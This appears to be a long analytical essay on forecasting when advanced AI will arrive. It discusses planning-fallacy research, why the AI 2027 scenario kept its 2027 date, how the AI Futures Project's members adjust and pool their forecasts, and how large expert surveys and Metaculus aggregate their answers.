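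The two dates agree if only one input is uncertain and raising it always makes arrival later. They also agree if the model only multiplies and divides independent lognormal inputs. They differ when the model adds up stages, as in the example above, where the median-parameter run gives three years and the median of the simulations is about four.

They can diverge even more when a milestone has several requirements. Suppose it needs both better algorithms and bigger data centres, and the waits for each are independent, with a median of five years and a σ of 1. The median-parameter run gives five years, but the chance that both are ready by then is 25%, and the median wait for the pair is 8.6 years. If either one were enough, the chance of arrival within five years would be 75% and the median wait would be 2.9 years. A median-parameter run can therefore give a date earlier or later than the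 median, depending on how the model combines its inputs.

Such a run is still a convenient way to see what a model does, because it produces one complete trajectory and a user can change one input and see how the trajectory moves. It does not show the uncertainty. An all-things-considered forecast, the forecaster's final view after allowing for what the model leaves out, cannot be run this way because it is a judgment with no inputs to set.

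### Evidence from everyday plans

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a project to go as planned even when one knows that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but those who finished took an average of 55.5. Both averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 30% of the students finished by the date they had guessed.

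Part of this gap could come from the type of number the students gave. If a best guess is the most likely date in a right-skewed distribution, most people should finish after it. In the lognormal example with a σ of 0.5, the chance of arrival before the mode was 31%, almost the same as the share of students who finished by their best guess. But the students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and only 49% of the students met them, when a much larger share should meet a true worst-case date.

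Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students to choose tasks they intended to finish within a week, predict when they would finish, and say how certain they were of meeting those dates. For academic work, the students expected to take 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74% certain on average, but only 37% finished in time. People who had knowingly given a modal date would not have been so confident of meeting it.

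To see how students made their predictions, the researchers recorded 78 of them thinking aloud about an upcoming assignment. About 71% of their thoughts involved planning the work and imagining it going well. Only 3% concerned possible problems, and 7% concerned past experience. This resembles a stepwise story, because each step is likely to work and the plan leaves out possible setbacks. However, the students' thoughts did not predict their accuracy, so the recordings do not establish that this way of thinking caused the error.

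A fourth study tested a remedy on 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer tutorial. One group received no prompt about the past, a second recalled when they had usually finished similar work, and a third also described how they could end up finishing the tutorial at their usual time.

| Group | Average prediction | Average actual time | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
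| No prompt | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% |
| Connected past work to this task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% |

Recalling the past made little difference to students' predictions until they connected it to the task. Their predictions were then as likely to be too late as too early, so the errors averaged out across the group, but the typical size of an error stayed about the same.

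Writing a pessimistic scenario does not necessarily make a person's estimate more pessimistic. In the first experiment in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), 78 students described how they would complete an assignment in a best case, a worst case or a realistic case. The worst-case stories included 5.9 problems on average, the realistic ones 0.5 and the best-case ones 0.1, so in the realistic stories almost nothing went wrong. The students then predicted when they would finish, and the type of story they had written made no significant difference to their predictions. On average they expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline, but they finished almost exactly on it.

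In a later experiment, students wrote both a best-case and a worst-case story, in either order. Their final predictions followed the best case, although the dates from the worst case were more accurate. Other people who read students' stories about completing a tax return did take the pessimistic ones into account. They predicted completion 6.4 days before the deadline after reading a pessimistic story, and 21.6 days before it after reading an optimistic one.

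This difference matters because people who forecast AI progress are mostly predicting other people's work, and Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long others would take. *How We Predict Time Usage* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reviews many studies and finds no general tendency to predict too little time, although software projects of at least 100 hours had a median overrun of about 20%. The experiments show that a plan made of likely steps can give a date that is much too early, but they do not show how many months to add to an AI forecast.

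A forum commenter named Linch made a similar comparison while discussing *AI 2027*. Linch's best estimate for a project might be six months, while a step-by-step plan for it might come to four. The extra two months allow for delays, some of which nobody can identify in advance. The estimate is more useful to someone who depends on the project being finished, and the plan is more useful to a colleague who wants to check the reasoning. Linch suggested reading the 2027 story as the plan and the team's later medians as the estimate with delays included. Lifland, however, says the team chose 2027 because it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

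### What detail costs and what it buys

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario makes the whole less probable, unless that detail was certain to follow from the rest. If a scenario has ten claims and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. With 50 claims that are each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance is 0.5%. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vaguer scenario would have been more likely to come true but given readers fewer specific hypotheses to examine.

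The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* explains that the group wanted to work events out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as "doom" or "utopia". Doing so can expose gaps in an argument. The group spent some time trying to write a slowdown ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find a realistic sequence of political events that would allow such a long delay. A single probability of a good outcome would not have revealed that difficulty. In the published version, humanity succeeds with little time to spare, and the company cannot be sure that its safety work has succeeded.

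A scenario's concrete claims can also be checked early, while a median date for AGI offers no comparable early test. *AI 2027* forecast that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld (basic computer tasks) and 85% on SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). *Checking in on AI-2027* found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% and 82% by the end of September 2025, and concluded that progress was only weeks behind the forecast. A commenter calculated from the SWE-bench scores that progress was at least a third slower than forecast, and pointed out that the OSWorld result came from a revised version of the test.

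A result that falls behind the scenario does not automatically count against the authors' medians, which were already later than the scenario. A detailed prediction is also hard to judge without another to compare it with. Kokotajlo made this point about his 2021 story, which anticipated training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars but also had Kamala Harris winning the 2024 presidential election. He asked anyone who took its errors as evidence against his judgment to produce an equally detailed story from the same year that had done better. *Checking in on AI-2027* reported the same difficulty in 2025, with no other known forecasts of the two test scores from around the same time.

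## Why the AI 2027 scenario was set in 2027

When the AI 2027 team started its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, so the story had AGI arriving that year. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The team kept the old date, largely because changing it would have meant rewriting much of a nearly finished text. Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year, and the team has mostly described the date that way since.

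### From first draft to publication

Kokotajlo had held his 2027 median since he joined OpenAI in late 2022. Lifland explained on AXRP that in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, where a worker has to notice mistakes and change approach. Kokotajlo thought companies had not yet trained AIs much on such tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of that training might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AIs would reach the top scores later than 2027 if the trend continued.

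Lifland wrote most of the first draft, although his own median was eleven years later than the story's date. The AI Futures Project has since published both men's medians for the period:

| Date | Stage of the project | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | First draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | Thomas Larsen joins as third full-time author | 2027 | 2035 |
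| December 2024 | Full draft complete | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | Publication | 2028 | 2031 |

The gap shrank from eleven years to three, mostly because Lifland moved towards Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo also moved one year towards Lifland, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for the timelines forecast. They estimated when AIs would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work at an AI company. Kokotajlo suspected that he found this argument convincing because events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, had already shaped his intuitions.

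The team considered setting the story about a year later. Kokotajlo later recalled that they decided against it because it would have taken a lot of extra time and would not really have changed the story's implications. He said they would have rewritten it if they had concluded from the timelines model that 2027 was implausible. Lifland told AXRP that they could easily adjust the scenario's figures for computing power, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a large job. Each period in the story followed from the last, so they could not simply insert another year.

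The authors agree on this sequence of events but describe the date differently. At launch, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that 2027 was Kokotajlo's "modal prediction", and suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page that described 2027 as "our modal (most likely) year", as though the whole team shared it. Lifland has said that most of the authors' modes were in 2027 or 2028. These descriptions are compatible, because the year one author considers most likely can be earlier than about 80% of the outcomes another author expects.

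These statements also refer to different milestones. Lifland's remark about modes concerned the Superhuman Coder, Alexander was writing about the intelligence explosion, and the front-page note is about AGI. All three milestones occur in 2027 in the scenario, but a forecaster who expected longer gaps between them could have a mode of 2027 for the first and 2028 or later for the last.

Kokotajlo's statements from the time suggest that his median was 2027 when he started writing the scenario. In February 2024 he wrote that the chance of AGI would reach 50% in about three years, and in January 2025 he still gave 2027 as his median. Nick Laing, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, had the impression that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when he started writing.

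### The forecasts published alongside it

The timelines forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic released with the scenario gave these medians and 80% intervals for the Superhuman Coder:

| Basis of forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extending the trend in the length of tasks AIs can do | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Model based on a benchmark and the remaining gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
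| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In the scenario, the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027. That is close to the medians the models give for Lifland and Jurkovic, but the all-things-considered medians are one to six years later than the scenario's date. Lifland's all-things-considered median is two or three years later than his models' medians because he allowed for the chance that the models were flawed or left something out, and because other ways of forecasting seemed to give later dates.

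The table includes only one of the scenario's authors, Lifland, and omits Kokotajlo, whose view set the scenario's date. Lifland later gave Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman Coder as early 2028, and Kokotajlo later said he had assigned about a 40% chance to AGI by the end of 2027. That probability is consistent with an AGI median of 2028, since another ten percentage points during 2028 would bring the total to 50%.

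Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that 2027 was one of the most likely years for the Superhuman Coder in all the model-based forecasts, but did not make the same claim about the all-things-considered forecasts. The main graph that the team circulated also came from a model, the benchmark-and-gaps model. Lifland later explained that the graph was close to the authors' overall views and that they had no time to make another, but he conceded that using it may have been a mistake because it made their timelines look shorter than they were.

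### The case for using the most likely year

The authors and their defenders have given several reasons for keeping the date. They say that 2027 was among the most likely years, and that the team told readers its medians were later. They also argue that AGI that soon would be serious enough to deserve a warning even if the chance was below 50%, and that a story following one person's coherent view is better than a compromise between several people's views. Critics have disputed each of these points.

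Laing asked why a team with medians of 2028 and 2031 had not chosen 2029 or 2030, and said that picking the most likely year felt "a bit" disingenuous. Lifland replied that using the mode was fine if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the team was open about it.

By that test, 2027 was acceptable to both Kokotajlo and Lifland. The end of 2027 was at about Kokotajlo's 40th percentile for AGI. Lifland described the scenario as roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which puts its dates near his 20th percentile for arrival. March 2027 was probably too early to pass the test for FutureSearch's forecasters, whose 10th percentile for the Superhuman Coder fell in that year.

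The test rules out some modes, because the chance of arrival before the mode shrinks as uncertainty grows. For a lognormal wait, that chance is Φ(−σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The mode passes only if σ is below about 1.04, meaning the 90th percentile of the wait is no more than about 14 times the 10th. A less certain forecaster would have to pick a date later than the mode.

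But most of the years in Jurkovic's 80% interval for the Superhuman Coder, which ran from 2026 to 2040, would pass this test. The appeal to the mode doesn't clearly favour 2027 over 2028 either, since the authors' modes were split between the two. Setting the story in 2028 would have kept it near the mode and also matched Kokotajlo's new median. The work of rewriting the scenario better explains why the date stayed at 2027 than any advantage of the mode does.

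The team disclosed its later medians in the first footnote on the scenario's front page and in Alexander's launch post, and Kokotajlo explained the difference between his median and mode to the journalist Kevin Roose. But the main text of the front page called the scenario the team's "best guess", and the team did not explain there what 2027 meant until more than seven months after publication. Lifland has accepted that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at launch, or taken the time to set the story later. He also thought that stronger caveats might have made the team less credible to readers who were not used to them. One critic doubted that more disclaimers would have helped, because a precise and heavily researched story looks confident regardless of the caveats attached to it.

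The argument about warning people depends on how much worse it is to warn too late than too early. Linch answered Laing's call for caution by saying that one could just as reasonably call it prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might arrive much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. Under the scoring rules for percentiles, the best date for a warning is the 20th percentile if each year of lateness does four times as much harm as a year of earliness, and the 40th percentile if it does one and a half times as much. To justify 2027 on these grounds, Lifland, for whom it was near the 20th percentile, needed to think lateness about four times as harmful, while Kokotajlo needed a much smaller difference.

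This calculation leaves out a problem that another forum commenter, Randaly, raised: the warning may seem refuted just before people need it. In that case, much of the harm from setting an early date comes at once, when the year ends and the predicted events have not happened.

Kokotajlo saw about a 60% chance that 2027 would end without AGI. Since his median was in 2028, at least ten of those 60 percentage points belonged to 2028. If 2027 passed without AGI, many people would stop listening, even though his forecast implied at least a one-in-six chance of AGI arriving the following year.

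Laing had a similar worry. He expected people to say the forecasters were always wrong and to miss the point of the story. He thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept it relevant for longer. He also argued that even 2030 would seem very soon to the general public. If so, a later date would have lost little of the urgency Linch wanted to preserve. This seems the strongest argument against 2027, because it holds even if an early warning is needed.

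How much the date hurts the scenario's reputation will depend on the state of AI at the end of 2027. One commenter argued that nobody will object to the title if AI has clearly stopped looking like a normal technology by then, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped if it hasn't. The second claim seems too hasty, since two more years could make a large difference to a forecast that is running slightly late. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that real progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029, which is after the year in the title but within the range of dates Laing suggested.

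### One author's view or the team's

Lifland said that the scenario followed Kokotajlo's timelines because it was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a mix of all the authors' views. Lifland preferred to give one person the final say rather than "design by committee", and said that the authors had few strong disagreements in any case. The other authors found 2027 plausible enough to work on the story.

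There is a good technical reason not to average the authors' dates. Lifland told AXRP that the time until AI automates coding is closely linked to how quickly AI improves afterwards. If full coding automation comes within a year, it probably took relatively little extra computing power and algorithmic progress, so the later steps are likely to need less as well. A scenario that took its date from a forecaster who expects slower progress and its takeoff from one who expects faster progress would combine two different views of how hard AI progress is.

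This justifies keeping the story consistent but not choosing any particular year. The team could have written a coherent scenario in which coding automation came in 2029 and the later steps took longer. Lifland has conceded that it "probably would have been reasonable" for him to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's. He had not really considered it, because 2027 seemed plausible enough and Kokotajlo was leading the project. At publication, a date midway between their medians would have been 2029 or 2030, the years Laing suggested.

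The front page also made it harder to see whose view the date represented, because it referred to "our best guess" and later to "our" modal year. If the scenario was Kokotajlo's, as Lifland describes, saying so prominently would have explained why a team whose other members had later medians published a story set in 2027.

### Other ways to date the story

Using Kokotajlo's median would have moved the scenario by only a year. The title would then have matched the number he gave when asked for his timelines, which would have reduced the need to explain what a mode is. The match would have been brief, because his median had moved to around 2030 by the end of 2025. Using Lifland's median would have set the story in 2031. By his own forecast, there was a 50% chance that AGI would come before then, so readers who treated the date as a deadline for preparing would have had a 50% chance of being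 too late.

Publishing several scenarios would show the uncertainty more directly. In 2025 Kokotajlo said that the team was working on an "AI 2032" scenario, as large as the first, to represent Lifland's median. He wanted there to be several big scenarios because it would be too difficult to keep updating one to match the team's latest views. Large scenarios require a lot of work. *AI 2027* took about 15 months from first draft to publication, and the group spent most of its time for a year on the next large scenario it released, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

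A few shorter stories would be more practical. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* with much less effort than *AI 2027* took, and a team could write brief accounts of AGI arriving in, say, 2027, 2031 and 2040, with a probability for each period. These accounts would have less of the detail that made *AI 2027* useful to argue with, but readers could not mistake any one of them for the whole forecast.

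Leaving dates out of the story would have been a bigger loss, because the early sections include forecasts for particular months that people could check, and the computing power available to the fictional company depends on the year. But the authors could have kept the dates in the text and left the year out of the title. They held a survey to choose the name, in which Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", his second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Looking back, he thought that only the third would have been better than the title they used. Discussions with others had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the number 27.

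Another commenter objected that the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been inaccurate, because only about seven paragraphs describe what superintelligence is like. Still, an undated title would have been the easiest of these alternatives, because it would not have required rewriting the story.

### How the team dated its next scenario

The group released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The AI Futures Project says it named the scenario after the year to which people in the story delay superintelligence, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario as a call for that delay. The authors consider the plan plausible enough to aim for but do not predict that governments will adopt it. For *AI 2027*, by contrast, they had said that they were not making a recommendation and that their goal was "predictive accuracy".

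In the new scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not deliberately delayed it. The group's announcement gives that year without calling it a mode or a median. In the forecasts that the group published the following month, the authors' medians for the Automated Coder, a much earlier milestone, ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. If coding were automated on Lifland's median date, superintelligence in 2030 would require a quick takeoff, while Kokotajlo's median date would leave two years or more for the takeoff.

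If superintelligence arrives in 2030, it will mean that governments did not carry out the plan, not that 2040 was a failed forecast. Checking the authors' timing against events requires using the 2030 date inside the story rather than the year in its title.

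## From several forecasters to one central estimate

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published three medians for the Automated Coder (AC): November 2027 from Kokotajlo, January 2029 from Halstead and January 2030 from Lifland. It gave no combined figure. Someone who quotes "the team's median" could therefore mean the output of a forecasting model, one member's all-things-considered forecast, or a reader's own pooled figure. These can differ by years even for the same milestone.

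### From a model's output to a judgement

Each member of the group chooses their own inputs to the model, so it has no single output. In August the members also had three ways to estimate how advanced an AI must be to count as an AC. One extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete, another extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, and the third extends the growth of the leading AI company's revenue. Each member weighted the three methods, and the model combined the results using those weights, so even one member's model output was a forecast pooled across methods.

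The member then adjusts the output for whatever the model leaves out. In April 2025, Lifland put his median for the Superhuman Coder (SC) at 2030, two or three years later than the medians from his two models, partly because he suspected that the models were flawed.

The models did contain mistakes. In May 2025 Lifland revised both after feedback, and their medians moved to 2029 and 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic also describe a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the SC. In their example, research at the halfway point should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug alone shifted the median by about nine months. Lifland could not have known about any particular error in April, but he was right to expect errors and to think that fixing them would probably lengthen the forecast.

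In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment, and that 2030 looked more accurate than the model's December 2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The uncorrected models' early dates may turn out to be closer, even though those models contained a bug.

An adjustment can also bring a date forward. The AI Futures Project reports that in January 2026 Lifland's median for the AC was about a year and a half later than his model's, while his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model overestimated the time from the AC to TED-AI because it left out AI's effect on chip research and on the wider economy.

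In his August forecast, Halstead used his judgement to adjust the whole curve his model produced. The model gave a 70% chance of the AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The chance of arrival between those dates stayed at about 20%, so nearly all of the probability he removed from the years before 2030 went to the years after 2035, roughly doubling the chance of arrival after 2035.

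Halstead thought the AC could come sooner because of early results from an evaluation of AIs' research judgement and because he expected heavier spending on computing. But he also thought AIs' unreliability might slow the trend in programmers' productivity, and he allowed for unforeseen problems. To update the TED-AI forecast for the new AC dates, he reweighted the model's simulations to match his judgement. Simulations in which the AC came before 2030 now counted for about six-sevenths as much as they had, and those in which it came after 2035 counted for about twice as much.

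Kokotajlo made only two small changes to his model's forecast. He made it slightly more confident because its three methods had produced similar results, and he moved it one month earlier to reflect how closely events were tracking the *AI 2027* scenario.

FutureSearch's April 2025 figure was already an aggregate of several forecasters' estimates. Its model gave a median of January 2032 for the SC, and its all-things-considered median was November 2033. Schwarz attributed the later date mainly to possible government intervention or geopolitical trouble, setbacks at AI companies, and the chance that the companies would not make coding AIs their top priority. Allowing for government intervention is hard to reconcile with the published forecast's assumption of no government slowdown. Lifland's adjustment was mostly for flaws in the model, so the two all-things-considered forecasts in the same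 row of the table adjusted for different things.

### Three ways to pool

The simplest way to combine several forecasts is to rank their medians and take the middle one. The AI Futures Project does this in its annual public survey, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the aggregate as "simply the median of each forecaster's median prediction". This aggregate is easy to explain and barely affected by one extreme forecast, but it discards the rest of each forecaster's probability distribution.

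Averaging quantiles uses each forecaster's whole probability distribution. This method averages the forecasters' 10th-percentile dates, then does the same for each of the remaining percentiles. Averaging probabilities, also called the linear pool, starts with a date and averages the forecasters' probabilities that the milestone will have arrived by then. It repeats this for every date.

The two averages can be very different. Suppose one forecaster spreads all the probability evenly over 2028 and 2029, and another spreads it evenly over 2038 to 2041. The linear pool puts half of the probability on each range. The quantile average puts all of it on 2033 to 2035, when both forecasters think arrival is impossible. Both averages have a mean in the middle of 2034, but the standard deviation is 5.6 years for the linear pool and 0.9 years for the quantile average.

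*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proved that this pattern is general. The two pools always have the same mean, and the quantile average has the lower variance unless all the forecasters give the same distribution. Drawing a date from the quantile average amounts to choosing a percentile at random and averaging all the forecasters' dates at that percentile. Drawing from the linear pool amounts to also choosing one forecaster at random and using only that person's date. The average result is the same, but only the linear pool keeps the spread between forecasters.

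A narrower forecast is better only if it doesn't understate the uncertainty. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the quantile average with the linear pool on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better, even where the linear pool was already overconfident, which is surprising because averaging quantiles narrows the forecast further. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reports less encouraging results from 49 studies in which experts estimated uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, a standard test at the 5% level would have rejected the hypothesis that the quantile average was statistically accurate.

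Neither result settles how to combine forecasts of AI dates. Forecasters of GDP growth mostly disagree by a percentage point or two, and they all expect a figure to be published. An AI forecast that gives some probability to the milestone never being reached has an infinite mean, so the theorem about equal means does not help. Even where the theorem applies, the medians of the two pools can differ.

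A few enormous answers also distort an average of dates. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. In Adamczewski's data from that survey, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

One remedy is to take the median probability at each date instead of the mean. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, this gives the same curve as taking the median date at each percentile. If the experts are independent and well calibrated, the median curve is better calibrated than the mean of their probabilities. This result may not apply to AI timelines, because the experts read each other's work and nobody yet knows whether their long-range forecasts are well calibrated.

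### Pooling the August forecasts

The median of the three AC medians is January 2029, which is Halstead's. Halstead's forecast is the middle one, or tied for it, at all three published percentiles (January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050), so taking the median of the three forecasts roughly reproduces Halstead's. The group's median would still be January 2029 if Lifland had moved his own to 2060.

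Averaging Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates gives a 10th percentile in February 2027, a median in December 2028 and a 90th percentile in May 2050. The averaged 90th percentile is twenty years later than Kokotajlo's and twenty years earlier than Lifland's, so it doesn't represent either forecaster's view.

The linear pool requires each person's probability on the same date, which means interpolating between the published percentiles. The table below does this with straight lines. Halstead's figure for January 2030 is the published 60%. Lifland's curve is assumed to rise steadily from zero in August 2026, when the forecast came out.

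| AC by | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| January 2028 | 53% | 19% | 30% | 34% |
| July 2028 | 61% | 27% | 40% | 43% |
| January 2029 | 69% | 35% | 50% | 51% |
| January 2030 | 86% | 50% | 60% | 65% |

With linear interpolation, the average passes 50% in early December 2028, but this method is crude because the real curves probably bend. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of waiting time suits right-skewed forecasts better and gives August 2028. The second half of 2028 is about as precise an estimate as the published figures allow.

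The pool's modal year is 2027, much earlier than its median. The pooled probability is about 26% for 2027, 17% for 2028 and 14% for 2029. More than half of the 2027 probability comes from Kokotajlo, who has a third of the weight. He is the most confident of the three and concentrates his probability in a short period, while Lifland and Halstead spread much of theirs over decades. The most confident forecaster tends to determine the peak of a linear pool, whether or not that confidence is justified. Without Kokotajlo, 2027 and 2028 would each have a probability of about 17% or 18%.

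The median also depends on who is in the pool:

| Members | Median of medians | Median of averaged probabilities (straight lines) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | January 2029 | December 2028 |
| Without Halstead | December 2028 | November 2028 |
| Without Lifland | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| Without Kokotajlo | July 2029 | August 2029 |

If the group had published without Kokotajlo's forecast, the median of medians would have been the midpoint of the other two members' medians, and the pooled estimate would have moved six to eight months later. A newspaper could have reported that the team had become more cautious, although nobody had changed their mind. Adding a member can have the same effect. A fourth member with a median of January 2035 would move the median of medians from January to July 2029, and the average of the medians by a year and a half, to June 2030.

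Halstead's arrival in August 2026 made little difference to the group's central estimate because his median happened to fall close to the midpoint between the other two. A group whose membership changes should recalculate its old estimate with the new members, or its new estimate without them, before claiming that its view has changed.

### When forecasters defer to each other

Pooling is most useful when each person brings separate information. Members of a small team talk constantly, and sometimes they adopt each other's numbers.

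In August, Kokotajlo openly took other people's views into account when setting one of his inputs, the doubling time for coding uplift. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one, so that no speedup counts as zero. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the group, who both felt the true figure was longer.

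The effect of this input can be calculated from the group's simplified version of the model. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift needed for the AC at 20. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, so it must rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the AC arrives after 21 months, in May 2028. If each takes three and a half months, it arrives after 15 months, in November 2027. Deference explains only part of this six-month difference, because Kokotajlo had other reasons to doubt the surveys, such as the likelihood that employees overestimate how much AI helps them. To that extent, any average of the two men's forecasts counts Lifland's opinion twice. The average also reflects Greenblatt's opinion, although he isn't in the pool, and Kokotajlo drew on Greenblatt's private estimate of current uplift as well.

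It often makes sense for forecasters to move towards the view of a colleague whose judgement they respect, and an all-things-considered forecast should take account of what well-informed people think. But others can be misled if they treat the adjusted forecasts as new evidence. Suppose two people would separately say 2028 and 2034, and each moves a third of the way towards the other. They now say 2030 and 2032, which narrows the gap from six years to two. If they repeat this from the new figures, the gap narrows to eight months. The average is still 2031 and nobody has learned anything about AI, but an outsider sees two experts who nearly agree and may conclude that the date is fairly certain.

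Greenblatt tries to prevent these cascades. In a comment on Ord's essay on broad timelines, he gave about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and explained that he usually states probabilities closer to the view he held before deferring to anyone. After deferring, his distribution is a bit wider and its median later. His practice helps people who want to combine his view with others, but his public number is not quite the one he would bet on. Readers need to know whether a forecast was made before or after deferring, and most forecasters don't tell them. Greenblatt says the two are hard to separate because he formed his views by talking to many people.

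Methods can also agree for reasons other than being right. Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods of estimating the AC gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But he chose all the inputs himself, and the three methods use the same model of AI progress. The group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs, and that Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set some of his inputs.

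Despite these discussions, the team's members still disagreed. A reader of the August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not drawn closer even as the milestones approached, and Lifland replied that this was "somewhat concerning". The persistent gap suggests that the two interpret the same evidence differently and have not found out why. However, for anyone pooling their forecasts, two sincere medians that are two years apart are more informative than a compromise between them.

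### Large surveys and forecasting platforms

Each member has less effect on the central estimate of a panel of hundreds or thousands of people, but the organisers still have to choose a pooling rule and a question. In the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) used the linear pool. They asked each respondent for three points on the probability curve, fitted a gamma distribution (a flexible right-skewed curve) to those points, and averaged the curves.

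They asked 1,714 people about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged curve reaches a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Another 774 people answered the equivalent question about every occupation, for which the curve reaches 50% in 2116 (2110 in Adamczewski's reconstruction). The surveyed researchers answered in October 2023, but the paper came out in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the survey as the most recent large expert survey in early 2026.

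In this survey, the aggregation rule matters most for early dates. A minority of respondents think full automation is likely within a few decades, and their high probabilities raise the average but barely affect the median. When Adamczewski took the median probability at each date, the chance of early automation fell and the chance of late automation rose, making the curve more confident. He chose the median mainly for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric one is about 1%. This method fails here because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result.

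The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. It reports each group's median answer. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest figures on AGI, from April and May 2026. For this question, AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

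The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40% (half of 80%), so 2050 is not the date by which they think AGI is 50% likely. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if medians from separate questions can be combined in this way. The forecast also concerns the panel's agreement, which could come some time after the technology. The institute has already corrected the wording of *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that it had presented forecasts about the panel's opinions as probabilities of the events themselves.

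Metaculus, the forecasting platform, takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. To count as AGI under its main question on the topic, a single system must be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of general knowledge and programming. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, nearly 2,000 people had answered, and in February 2026 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

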